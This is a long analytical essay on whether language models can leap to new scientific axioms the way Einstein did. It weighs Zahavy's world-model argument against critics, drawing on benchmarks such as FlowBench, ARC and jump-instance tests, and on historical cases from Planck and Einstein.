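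Einstein imagined changing a scene as well as seeing what was in it. In *FlowBench* (2026), people and models answered questions about a scene after an imagined motion. Some questions were about relations, such as which of two objects is closer, and others were about whether objects lay within a certain distance.

| | Relations | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.2% | 71.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.2% | 85.6% |
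| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | 89.5% | 80.6% |

People got 84% of the questions right when the motion didn't change the right answer and 68.5% when it did. On questions about which object was further away, they scored 54% after such a change, and every mistake was the answer that would have been right before the motion. They had failed to update the scene in their minds, which is what Zahavy thinks people can do and LLMs can't.

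People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so *FlowBench* calls the comparison indicative. The questions are also about where things are, not about forces. Longer sequences of actions may be harder for models. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models shuffled pictures from a simulated household and asked them to put the pictures in the order that a series of actions would produce. The models fell further behind people as the series grew longer, though these models are older than the ones in *FlowBench*.

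### What "structurally incapable" could mean

If LLMs cannot jump because they have learned only from text, the fault is in their training data, not their structure. Developers would already have removed it from the leading models, which also learn from images and often from sound and video.

The transformer design cannot be the cause either if the proposed remedy is to work, because Genie, the interactive world model that Zahavy recommends, consists largely of transformers. Nor does the lack of a body explain it, since an agent inside a simulated world has no body. Zahavy even allows that a mathematician's simulation would be of formal systems, where there is nothing to feel.

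Zahavy's remedy best fits the reading that a language model *on its own* has no simulated world in which to act. Gradient Flow's *What Comes After Language Models* reads him in roughly this way, as arguing that language and formal reasoning may not be enough by themselves, and calls the remedy a research hypothesis. This version of the claim is much easier to defend. It also does not apply to AI agents that can write and run simulations, as many now can, or to the agents in *DiscoverPhysics* that carried out experiments in worlds with altered gravity.

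### From Veo to Genie

Google's Veo generates realistic video from a description. An unsupported apple falls in its clips, but Zahavy argues that this is only because unsupported objects usually fall in the training videos. Veo continues a scene without letting anyone intervene in it. Genie, by contrast, accepts actions, so an agent could in principle test what would happen if it cut the elevator's cable.

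Bruce and colleagues (2024) trained the first version of Genie on about 30,000 hours of video of platform games, with no record of which buttons the players pressed. One part of the system compares successive frames and assigns each change to one of eight codes. Because there are so few codes, each comes to stand for something the player controls, such as moving left or jumping. Another part learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. After training, a user supplies the code, and the system generates the next frame to match.

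A passive video generator learns the probability

*P*(next frame | earlier frames),

while Genie learns

*P*(next frame | earlier frames, action).

This is an advance, but Genie, like Veo, learned from what usually happens in recordings. An apple in Genie falls for the same reason Zahavy gives for Veo.

Adding an action also doesn't guarantee a correct answer to a "what if" question. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Zahavy cites, distinguishes observing an event from bringing it about. Players mostly jump when there is a gap or an enemy ahead. A system that learns from their games may therefore associate jumping with gaps and enemies, and predict badly what happens when someone jumps on empty ground.

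Zahavy partly accepts this, because he places his hopes in future versions built on consistent physics "rather than just pixels". In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a world model for robots must represent the physical structure that determines what an action will do, so that it can be used to answer questions about interventions.

Later versions of Genie look far better. Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, produces scenes that a user can explore for a few minutes at 24 frames a second. DeepMind acknowledged that the range of actions was limited and that the system had trouble with interactions between several agents. In January 2026, DeepMind opened an experimental version to some paying subscribers, with a limit of 60 seconds per scene.

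Video generators can make realistic-looking videos that don't obey physics. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 physical scenarios, gave video generators the beginning of each, and compared the generated continuations with the real footage. A score of 100% meant that a generated video matched the real one as closely as two recordings of the same event matched each other. The best model scored 29.5%, and OpenAI's Sora, which made the most realistic-looking videos, scored 10%.

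Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video generators on simulations of simple objects moving according to known laws. The generators predicted well when a test resembled the training videos, but not when it didn't. After training on slow and fast balls, they tended to give a ball of medium speed one of the speeds they had already seen. After training on red balls and blue squares, they turned a blue ball into a blue square. The generators were matching each test to the nearest familiar example instead of applying a law of motion. Both studies tested passive video generators that are now old, and newer or interactive systems may do better. But Einstein's cabin in deep space is the kind of unfamiliar case that these generators got wrong.

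The meaning of "world model" is also uncertain. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the 世界科学 article's writers that the term has come to stand for everything current AI systems lack. She thinks researchers do not yet know what such a model should contain, or whether an internal picture of the physical world would produce general intelligence.

### Cutting the cable in code

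Current language models can simulate cutting the elevator's cable without Genie, by writing and running a short program. Suppose the physicist drops a ball from 1.5 metres and the cable breaks 0.3 seconds later. By then, in deep space, the floor has moved 0.44 metres towards the ball and is approaching it at 2.94 m/s. Nothing accelerates after the break, so the floor covers the remaining 1.06 metres at constant speed in 0.36 seconds.

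If the same cabin hangs from a cable on Earth, the ball has fallen 0.44 metres and is moving at 2.94 m/s when the cable breaks. The cabin then falls with the same acceleration as the ball, so the ball still approaches the floor at 2.94 m/s and reaches it 0.36 seconds later. In both cases, the ball lands 0.66 seconds after its release.

A program with no body or learned world model has now carried out the intervention that Zahavy asks for and found that the two situations agree. He could answer that the AI still felt nothing, but then his argument would rest on sensation alone. Genie wouldn't provide the feeling of weight either, because it only supplies images.

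An agent with a simulator must also decide whether the agreement holds only for falling balls or is a law that covers light and clocks too. A world model therefore does not remove Zahavy's "critical bottleneck", the step from simulation to axioms.

The sociologist of science Harry Collins objects more broadly to discovery by simulation. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he argues that a computer working with models is in a closed space, where people have already settled what counts as data. In the 1980s, for example, researchers said that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws, but its data already fitted them. Collins accepts that computers can make real discoveries inside such spaces. In 1993, the physicist Cristopher Moore used a numerical search to show that three equal masses can follow one another around a figure of eight. This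 was a new solution of Newton's laws, but no amount of searching for such solutions would have changed the laws.

A simulator could even count against a correct new law. A programmer who builds a simulator from Newton's mechanics will usually make light travel in straight lines. A horizontal beam then hits the far wall slightly low in the accelerating cabin, but not in the cabin on Earth. An AI that trusted this simulator would conclude that the cabins differ and reject the equivalence principle. To prevent this, the programmer would have to make gravity bend light, which Einstein used the principle to predict.

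A world model that learns from video avoids that mistake, because recordings show what the world does whether or not anyone has a theory of it. But the effect is much too small to appear in video. If an image of a 3-metre cabin is 1,280 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 2.3 millimetres, and the light drops by roughly 2 × 10⁻¹³ of a pixel. Developers would have to train the system on readings from extremely precise instruments instead. The system would then be finding patterns in data, which Zahavy rejects as the route to general relativity, and nobody had that data in 1907.

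## Does reaching new axioms require physical experience?

Even if Einstein reached the equivalence principle by imagining how falling and acceleration feel, Zahavy still has to show that every reasoner needs such an experience to find axioms of this kind.

Requiring "physical experience" could mean that a reasoner needs a body, or only that its symbols must connect with something outside language, such as a simulated world. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, defend the weaker requirement. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and argue that an LLM agent in a digital environment could have all four. Zahavy would probably agree, since he recommends a world model rather than a robot. A critic therefore has to show that a reasoner needs neither a body nor a simulation. Zheng-Xin's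 graviton derivation shows this for the equivalence principle, but it uses physics developed after 1907. Other critics look for leaps to new axioms that a person or system has actually made.

### Recognising one structure in two places

In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) argues against what he calls the Embodiment Necessity Thesis, the claim that scientific abduction requires a reasoner whose own body is in continuous contact with the world through sensing and movement. Zahavy never made so strong a claim, and Einstein only imagined the fall from a roof that led to his idea. Farmer acknowledges that the thesis is his own reading of what such arguments imply.

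His counterexample is identity abduction, the recognition that two separately developed structures are the same, for which he sets four conditions:

1. Nobody supplied the correspondence in the prompt or the surrounding context.
2. The hypothesis specifies which object in one structure matches which object in the other.
3. It has at least one consequence that someone can check independently.
4. The check comes after the hypothesis.

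The second condition rules out loose analogies, such as the remark that an atom is like a solar system, which nobody can refute. A claim that two equations have the same solutions can be refuted by finding a solution to one that doesn't solve the other.

Farmer thinks a reasoner can notice such identities by changing how it represents a problem. A table of heights and a contour map contain the same information, but a steep slope is obvious on the map because the lines are close together. He calls this "representational grounding". It differs from Harnad's symbol grounding, which concerns what a word refers to.

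Scientific diagrams are useful here because drawing conventions tend to follow the mathematics. A stretch looks the same after half a turn, but an arrow with one head would point the opposite way, so scientists draw the stretch as a short line instead. People who study quite different kinds of stretching therefore draw similar pictures.

Farmer's example comes from a session on 10 July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that can read images. The model was given a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the permanent change in the distances between free-floating objects after a gravitational wave has passed. It was told to search the web for similar-looking images and examine their sources for possible improvements to the theory in the figure, with no mention of any other field.

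Claude noticed that a sphere covered in short lines resembled maps of weak lensing, the slight stretching of distant galaxies' images by the gravity of matter in front of them. Astronomers use the Kaiser–Squires method to map this matter from the stretching. Claude proposed that this method and the memory calculation had the same mathematical structure.

Both calculations start with a number at every point on a sphere and use its second derivatives to get a pattern of stretches. Mathematicians build any such set of numbers from standard patterns labelled ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which get finer as ℓ grows. Going from numbers to stretches and back multiplies each pattern by

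½(ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2).

This is 12 for ℓ = 2 and 60 for ℓ = 3, but zero for ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1, so nobody can recover the two broadest kinds of pattern from the stretches. The memory calculation has the same factors, apart from a constant 2, and loses the same patterns.

Farmer notes that this is one case and that a person chose the strategy of looking for similar pictures. The figure contained labels and equations, so the drawing may not have been the clue. The session belonged to a longer research programme with the same model, and he can't rule out help from earlier material. The first checks took place within the same project, and he doesn't claim that the match is new.

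The match was also probably easier than he suggests. He says the two fields share no vocabulary precise enough to connect them, but they do share notation. Ezra Newman and Roger Penrose introduced the standard mathematics for such patterns in 1966, while studying gravitational radiation, and cosmologists later adopted it. A model trained on both literatures could have followed the shared notation or reproduced the connection from its training text. Farmer's first condition excludes hints in the prompt but not in the training text.

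A bigger limitation is that this identity is mathematical, as Farmer says. Once someone proposes it, a calculation can check it, so the result is a theorem. The equivalence principle fits his conditions fairly well, although his paper does not classify it as an identity abduction. But no calculation from the physics of 1907 could have shown that clocks and light obey it. Claude's match is evidence that a system without a body can recognise a hidden identity, but not that it would base a new physical theory on one.

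### Bodies built the library

A defender of embodiment can answer that people with bodies made the diagrams. Farmer agrees, but replies that the thesis is about "who must have the body, not about whether bodies built the library". If the defender means only that human knowledge began with bodies, language models already benefit from this, because they learn from what those people wrote and drew. That claim would give developers no reason to add a body or a world model.

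This reply answers the claim that the reasoner itself needs a body. A defender could still say that the next axiom will depend on an experience nobody has recorded. That may be true of some future theory, but the equivalence principle is a poor example of this, because the law that all bodies fall alike had been in print for centuries.

To test his idea, Farmer proposes the Diagram Abduction Benchmark, or DAB-30. A system would receive thirty scientific figures without being told which field they came from. Some have a known counterpart in another field. Others are decoys that look right but break a crucial property, and for the rest nobody knows whether a counterpart exists. The system has to propose a match and try to refute it, or abstain. The scoring penalizes a false match more than a missed one.

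Testers would also remove the text from the figures, or supply only the equations or only prose, to find out which part helps. Farmer accepts that his theory would lose its distinctive content if keyword search worked as well as diagram search. He reports no results in his August paper. Even a high score would measure only how well a system matches existing structures, which is just part of inventing an axiom.

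### Planck's quantum

Balani and Panda use a historical example, Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation of frequency ν in portions of

*E* = *h*ν,

where *h* is a constant. In their account, classical physics implied that a hot body would radiate infinite energy, mostly at high frequencies. This "ultraviolet catastrophe" was so intolerable that Planck changed the assumptions of physics, and he did not need to imagine any bodily sensation to do so.

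The history is different in an important respect, because Planck had new measurements to fit. In 1899, he believed he had derived Wilhelm Wien's formula, which makes the radiation proportional to ν³*e*^(−*h*ν/*kT*) in modern notation, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. In the autumn of 1900, Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured long infrared wavelengths in Berlin and found far more radiation than Wien's formula allowed. At 1,000 kelvin and a wavelength of 51 micrometres, the formula gives only about a quarter of the correct amount. Rubens told Planck on 7 October, and Planck soon had a formula that fitted, with the radiation proportional to

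ν³ / (*e*^(*h*ν/*kT*) − 1).

These errors were at low frequencies, the opposite end of the spectrum from the catastrophe. Paul Ehrenfest coined the phrase "ultraviolet catastrophe" only in 1911, and historians such as Martin Klein and Thomas Kuhn doubted that the problem had motivated Planck in 1900. Balani and Panda also describe the evidence inconsistently, writing that observation "decisively contradicted" the classical prediction but later calling the failure "not-yet-observed". Planck had the kind of error signal that Zahavy says Einstein lacked.

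The step from the new formula to *E* = *h*ν is still relevant. Planck worked out what entropy the formula implied and looked for a way of counting that would produce it. The number of ways to share *P* equal portions of energy among *N* oscillators is

*W* = (*N* + *P* − 1)! / (*P*!(*N* − 1)!).

For example, there are 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 ways to distribute two portions of energy among three oscillators. Boltzmann's relation *S* = *k* ln *W* turns this count into an entropy, and the result agrees with Planck's formula if each portion is *h*ν. None of this reasoning depends on how anything feels physically. But Planck already knew the formula he had to reach, so his case shows how someone can find an assumption behind a known result, not how to make a leap without data.

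Planck may not have been the one who made the jump. Kuhn argued in 1978 that Planck used the portions of energy only as a counting device, and that Einstein and Ehrenfest were the first to see that energy had to be discontinuous. Historians still disagree about this. Balani and Panda accept that Planck at first treated quantisation as a formal device.

Einstein's paper on light quanta, from March 1905, is a better example for them. He did begin with the infinite energy that classical theory predicts. He then compared the entropy of high-frequency radiation with that of a gas. When a gas of *n* molecules expands from volume *V*₀ to *V*, its entropy rises by *kn* ln(*V*/*V*₀). For radiation of energy *E*, the corresponding change is

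*k*(*E*/*h*ν) ln(*V*/*V*₀).

The two expressions agree if *n* = *E*/*h*ν, so Einstein proposed that the radiation behaves as if it consisted of separate portions of energy *h*ν. He may have pictured particles, but his argument depends on the same formula appearing in two places, and no one can sense the entropy of light. If Einstein could reach a radical hypothesis this way, simulated sensation is not the only way to reach one.

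### Does error have to cost energy?

Balani and Panda have their own explanation of what language models lack. They hold that a system can generate a genuinely new axiom only if its errors have a physical cost. If *E*_cost is the energy an operation uses and ε is the distance between its answer and the truth, they require

∂*E*_cost/∂ε > 0,

which means that larger errors must cost more energy. Holding on to a bad rule would then become so expensive that the system had to revise it.

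Their historical examples are Planck, who spent years on failed derivations, and Boltzmann, who suffered professionally for defending atoms. Neither example shows that a physicist's brain burns more energy when a theory is further from the truth. A system also can't respond to an error it hasn't detected, so the criterion would have to be limited to detected errors. Many AI agents already meet that criterion, because an agent that runs a program, sees it fail and tries again uses more computation, and therefore more energy, than one whose first attempt works.

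Balani and Panda also offer a theorem about the entropy of a model's output, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

*H* is about 0.33 if a model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and about 0.69 if it gives them 50% each. According to the theorem, *H* depends only on the model's weights, the text it has received and a "temperature" setting that controls how random its choices are. This is correct, because those three things determine the probabilities.

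They then conclude that *H* can't depend on whether the text resembles the training data or requires the model to go beyond it. This does not follow, because *H* can change whenever the text changes. The same model could give probabilities of 90% and 10% on a familiar problem and 50% each on an unfamiliar one. The theorem also doesn't limit what a model can discover. A model could produce a sentence stating a new axiom with high or low entropy. Likewise, a person's next thought depends on their brain state and what they perceive, not directly on whether the thought is true.

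Balani and Panda support the theorem with experiments by Ahmed Gamal Eldin. He tested three Llama models, with 3 billion to 70 billion weights, on tasks ranging from recalling known results to reasoning about situations unlikely to be in their training data. The largest model's accuracy fell from 100% on the easiest kind of task to 17% on the hardest, but its entropy changed by only 0.011. Across 1,000 examples given to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, accuracy varied by 33.2 percentage points and entropy by 0.019.

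These models evidently gave little sign of when they were likely to be wrong. This is a weakness in a scientific assistant, but being overconfident is different from being unable to think of a hypothesis. Balani and Panda propose a fairer test of their own idea, which they have not run. A system that loses energy when it makes errors should produce hypotheses that get worse more slowly as problems become more complex. They accept that if only its confidence became more accurate, this would count against the stronger form of their claim.

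### Four routes in mathematics

Mathematics raises a problem for Zahavy's argument even if his critics are wrong. He wants a mathematician's simulation to explore formal systems, but these consist of symbols and rules, which a language model can read about and try out in a proof checker such as Lean. So either language models can already reach new axioms in mathematics, or something other than a lack of sensation prevents them.

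In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Silvère Gangloff of the University of Ostrava doubts that there is a single jump. He describes four ways mathematicians have found new concepts, without claiming the list is complete.

One way to reach new axioms is to formalise something people already do. In 1936, Alan Turing turned the work of a clerk following a rulebook into a mathematical object, now known as the Turing machine. Anyone can watch a clerk, and language models have read a great deal about how people calculate and prove things. Gangloff thinks the hard part is seeing that such a practice is worth formalising.

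Mathematicians also borrow from science. In the 1950s, they wanted to know when a fixed rule could convert an endless series of rolls of one die into rolls of another, and back. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy from physics to this problem. A fair four-sided die has an entropy of 2 bits per roll. So does a five-sided die that lands on one side half the time and on each of the other four an eighth of the time. In 1970, Donald Ornstein proved that the conversion is possible exactly when the two entropies are equal.

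A hard problem can also make a new idea necessary. Roots are enough to write a solution to *x*⁵ = 2, but not to *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0. To explain the difference, Évariste Galois associated each equation with a group, a set of ways to rearrange its solutions. More examples of equations would not have produced that concept.

The remaining route is to connect distant fields. In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network that found a correlation between algebraic and geometric properties of knots. Mathematicians then worked out and proved the theorem that explained it.

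Borrowing from science is the only route with a clear link to physical experience, and Gangloff thinks world models might help there. An agent that kept changing the conditions in a simulated system might notice a quantity that never changes, or one that only increases, and use it elsewhere. On the other routes, he sees the obstacle as introducing a new *kind* of object, because a search like AlphaEvolve's takes the kind of object as given.

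Gangloff conjectures that current systems mainly recombine what they have learned and so cannot introduce new kinds of object, however long they run. He acknowledges that he bases this on a pattern in their successes so far, not on a proof. It is also hard to distinguish recombining old ideas from introducing a new kind of object, since he grants that every new definition is built from existing ones. For example, a group, in modern terms, is a set with an operation that obeys a few rules. A system that recombines definitions could write that down, but the hard part would be recognising its importance.

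*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* describes Saldaña-Ulloa's conjecture that the irreducible part of discovery is withdrawing old axioms. This is nearly the opposite of Zahavy's view that a machine could remove bad axioms by systematic search but could not invent good ones.

### Knowledge that passes by word of mouth

Collins thinks researchers look for intelligence in the wrong place because it belongs to groups of people, just as English belongs to the community that speaks it and not to any one speaker. In his view, scientists at the frontier need to belong to a community that can invent new language for unforeseen problems, and language models don't belong to one.

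Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example of what written sources leave out. Many scientists who tried to build a certain high-voltage laser from circuit diagrams put its heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied the way it mounted the capacitor, upside down just above the electrode, which kept the wire short. They did not need to know why this mattered. Scientists came to widely understand only later that a long wire has too much inductance and so resists rapid changes in current.

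Conversation also teaches scientists what to ignore. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper by a physics professor who rejected their standard method of detection. They chose not to study it, partly because of its style and because they didn't know the journal. One added that he knew the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein". Collins and Thorne argue that a model that judged ideas by how often they appear in print would reject every innovation at the start.

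However, they say that new ideas can come from individual brilliance, chance or even craziness, and that expert communities then refine or discard them. This explains how a proposal becomes established science, but not why a language model could not make one. Einstein was a patent clerk in Bern in 1907. He talked physics with friends, but he could state the equivalence principle in words that physicists already used.

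Collins and Thorne tested language models with a variant of the Monty Hall problem set after an apocalypse. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. In April 2025, all twenty models they tried recommended switching. All ten people whose answers they counted considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car.

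Collins and Thorne discarded four other human replies and had explained the standard solution to the people beforehand, which may have drawn attention to what was new. The models are also well out of date. Collins and Thorne predict that later models will give the human answer once people have written about the puzzle, but better reasoning would produce the same improvement. Separating the two explanations would require variants that nobody has published. They mention one that counts against their view, in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and they call its success a puzzle.

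Philosophers disagree about whether language models can have tacit knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites Budding's argument that LLMs can acquire one form of it, as internal structure that systematically produces their behaviour. This would not satisfy Collins, who thinks the important knowledge belongs to a group. But he and Thorne imagine placing an LLM among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their conversations, as Collins did for 45 years. The model would also need something like a general apprenticeship in physics. On this view, language models are kept from the frontier by a lack of access and training, which developers could in principle provide.

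### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations make different predictions, at least if their supporters state them precisely enough.

| Proposed by | What a new idea needs | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahavy | Simulated physical experience | Adding an interactive world model lets a language model find new physical axioms | A language model finds one without a simulation |
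| Farmer | For identities, a representation that exposes the shared structure | Diagrams reveal matches between fields that searches by words miss | Simpler searches do as well |
| Balani and Panda | A physical cost that rises with error | Such a cost improves hypotheses on complex problems | A system without it finds a new axiom |
| Gangloff | In mathematics, several separate abilities | Skill at searching does not carry over to inventing new kinds of object | Search alone produces a new kind of object that proves fruitful |
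| Collins and Thorne | Membership of an expert community | Models fail on new questions until people write about them | Models reliably answer new, unpublished questions |

If a language model trained only on text failed to find a new physical axiom, this would not show which explanation is right, because Zahavy, Balani and Panda, and Collins all expect it to fail, and Farmer does not claim that it would succeed. Success would refute Zahavy and, if the model's errors had no physical consequences, Balani and Panda as well.

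To learn from failures, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. They could give one copy of a model an interactive simulator, let another take part in a research group's discussions, and leave a third unchanged, with the same amount of computation for all three. If only the copy with the simulator began to propose fruitful axioms, that would be much better evidence for Zahavy's argument than Einstein's recollections. None of these papers reports such a comparison.

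## What do tests show about language models and new hypotheses?

Most experiments test only part of the jump, because the researchers give the model much of what Einstein had to find for himself. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of work on abduction in language models, distinguishes generating explanations from selecting among them. According to The Decoder, Zahavy concedes that language models can select among known explanations. Success on a test therefore counts against his argument only to the extent that the model had to come up with something nobody gave it.

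### Explaining a few observations

In the simplest tests, a model gets a rule and a result and must infer the case, as in the example of the hard loaf that somebody may have forgotten to cover. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how well models such as GPT and Llama handled short, formal problems in abduction and deduction. The models generally did worse on abduction, which fits Zahavy's view that they are better at deduction. But the answers to these problems only connect things that the question already mentions. The models may also have scored low because they have learned to reject fallacies, and arguments like the one about the loaf are textbook fallacies when judged as deductions.

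Zahavy treats the ARC puzzles as a test of the second stage of abduction, in which a reasoner infers the best explanation of an observation. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, then a final grid whose partner is missing. For example, the first grid of every pair might have scattered coloured squares, and the second might have the same squares at the bottom of their columns. The solver has to work out that the squares fall and draw the missing grid.

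In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first version of ARC, using a lot of computation. Chollet's foundation released a harder version in March 2025, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on it. If the puzzles do test the second stage of abduction, language models are now good at that stage.

However, the puzzles test induction as Zahavy defines it. He compares induction to writing a function that passes a set of unit tests. An ARC solver does the same, but with three or four tests instead of thousands. The puzzle's designer also guarantees that a rule exists and involves nothing outside the grids, whereas Einstein had no such guarantee about falling bodies.

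A third version, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. At its release, people could finish every game, while the leading models scored under 1% on a scale that compares the number of actions they take with the number people take. Developers have since released several generations of models, so that score doesn't show what current models can do. But the games require the kind of intervention that Zahavy thinks language models lack, so they test his argument better than the static puzzles do.

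In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), Yunxin Sun and Abulhair Saparov asked language models for general hypotheses. Their program generates a small world of categories and properties, hides some of its facts, and gives the model observations that the hidden facts would explain. If Rex, Fido and Bella are all dogs and all slow, one good hypothesis is that all dogs are slow. Saying separately that each dog is slow would also account for the observations, but it only repeats them. Sun and Saparov therefore scored hypotheses for simplicity as well as correctness.

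The models did well in simple worlds, but their hypotheses got worse as the worlds grew more complex. Neither worked examples nor reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers solved this. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The task required the models to supply a general rule, which is more than finding a case, but they wrote the rule using categories and properties that the program had already named.

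Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, tested models in a situation closer to that of a physicist whose theory has failed. Their test, Elenchos, gives a model a formal system and a second system whose rules may differ. The model has to decide whether the rules have changed and, if so, which changes explain the difference in behaviour. One of the systems is the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which every computation consists of substituting one expression into another.

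The models often detected that something had changed but had trouble identifying what. When several changes interacted, the models often found only some of them. Letting the models reason longer helped only modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call that finding preliminary.

Astronomers were in a similar position with Mercury. Newton's theory was the reference system, Mercury's orbit differed slightly from its predictions, and for more than half a century nobody could find which rule was at fault. People therefore have the same difficulty as the models. The comparison doesn't extend to the equivalence principle, because Einstein didn't reach it from a mismatch between prediction and observation. It is also inexact for Mercury, because models in Elenchos are told to look for a changed rule, while Le Verrier had good reason to look for a planet.

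### Giving up the obvious answer

In August 2026, Dai Shi, Xiaoyu Li and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato tried to define the jump precisely enough to measure it. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* divides the jump into four steps and tests whether a model can take the second, which is to abandon its default answer when the stated constraints exclude it. They call a problem a "jump instance" if its constraints rule out the default and leave exactly one correct answer, apart from differences in naming. They define the default with Kan extensions, a standard mathematical construction that fills in missing data without using the constraints.

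The smallest example is abstract, but one can picture it as a hidden room with one entrance and one exit. The model has to specify how many positions the room contains, which one the entrance leads to, and how a switch rearranges them. The switch never moves the entrance's position, and pressing it twice puts everything back. With no further information, the default is a room with a single position and a switch that does nothing.

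Two constraints exclude that answer. The switch has to move something, and the room has at most three positions. The correct answer then follows:

1. The entrance's position doesn't move, so there must be another position that does.
2. Pressing the switch twice puts that position back, so it must trade places with a third.
3. Three is the most the room can hold, so there are no others.

The room therefore contains one position that stays put and two that swap. A room with up to four numbered positions has 25 possible arrangements (1 + 2 + 6 + 16 for rooms of one, two, three and four positions). Three of these are correct, since any of the three positions can be the one that stays put, so a random guess succeeds 12% of the time. Larger problems put several such rooms in a row or make the switch move positions in longer cycles. In the hardest problems, a random guess has less than one chance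 in a billion of succeeding.

Shi and colleagues gave fourteen models 259 problems, written with made-up words so that the models could not recognise the mathematics. The problems had constraints that ruled out the answer the models were expected to give by default. Each model also got the same problems without those constraints, to check that it had the expected default, and versions whose constraints made the default correct. The main results were for GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one set of problems, these three gave the default answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. They also answered correctly in all 54 trials in which the default was correct, so they weren't simply avoiding it.

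All fourteen models together returned to the default only once in 13,300 constrained answers, but a model can avoid the default and still give a wrong answer. Two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, almost never returned to the default but broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 answers. Other models failed mostly because they ran out of space. When Shi and colleagues let four of them write up to 18,000 tokens instead of 12,000, their correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432. Such a large gain from 50% more space suggests that much of their failure was not structural.

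Shi and colleagues suggest that if Zahavy is right, models should keep giving the default answer even after the constraints have ruled it out. Zahavy could reject this prediction, because the three steps that solve the smallest problem are a deduction from the stated rules, and he thinks language models are quickly mastering deduction. A program that tries every possibility took about two seconds or less on each of the six small problems that Shi and colleagues timed. So the experiment shows that several models can give up a habitual answer when someone tells them what is wrong with it.

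Shi and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, so the models did not have to notice an anomaly or invent a new kind of object. They also did not test what makes someone start looking for a new theory, or how to judge one before anyone knows whether it is correct.

Models do worse when they have to write the exception themselves. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* describes a benchmark by Patrick Cooper and Alvaro Velasquez in which a model must propose a hypothesis that overrides a default but leaves unrelated expectations unchanged. For example, it might have to explain why penguins do not fly without concluding that sparrows don't either. The leading models did far worse than a rule-based program. This suggests that models scored well on the hidden-room problems partly because they were given the constraints, although the two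 benchmarks also differ in other ways.

Shi and colleagues have defined further steps that they have not yet tested, and these would be more revealing. Suppose the hidden room may contain four positions instead of three. Two answers are then acceptable at first, because the room may or may not have a second position that the switch leaves alone, and a later observation is needed to decide between them. Physicists faced a similar choice in 1913, when Nordström's theory and Einstein's both agreed with special relativity and with Newton's theory for weak fields, but made different predictions about Mercury. Shi and colleagues also describe problems in which an acceptable early answer leads to a dead end. A model would then have to withdraw its earlier conclusion, as Einstein did in 1915 when he gave up the draft theory he had published with Grossmann.

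### Rediscovering physics from old texts

A more direct test of Zahavy's claim would recreate Einstein's situation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to 科技日报. Developers would train a language model only on text written up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Hassabis regards this as a test of general intelligence in machines.

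The 1911 cutoff is too late to test the jump that Zahavy writes about. Einstein put the equivalence principle in an article he submitted in December 1907, and in 1911 he published his first calculation of how the Sun bends starlight. A model trained on the physics journals would therefore already have the principle and some of its consequences. It would still have to find that gravity curves spacetime, which Einstein realised only in 1912, and doing so would be remarkable. But testing whether a model can find the equivalence principle requires a cutoff before December 1907. The training data should also include German texts, since Einstein and many of the physicists he was responding to published in German.

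Michael Hla, an independent researcher, used an even earlier cutoff, training a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. According to 科技日报, he gave the model the elevator thought experiment and descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model usually failed, producing plausible period prose that showed no understanding of how the phenomena were related. Occasionally it did better. In one answer about the photoelectric effect, it proposed that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta.

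This answer may have come partly from the model's training text. In the late 1890s, the physicist George Stokes proposed that X-rays, which had just been discovered, were a rapid succession of independent pulses in the ether. A model trained on text from before 1900 could have picked up that idea and applied it to ordinary light. That would still be a hypothesis by analogy, but the model would not have invented the idea of pulses.

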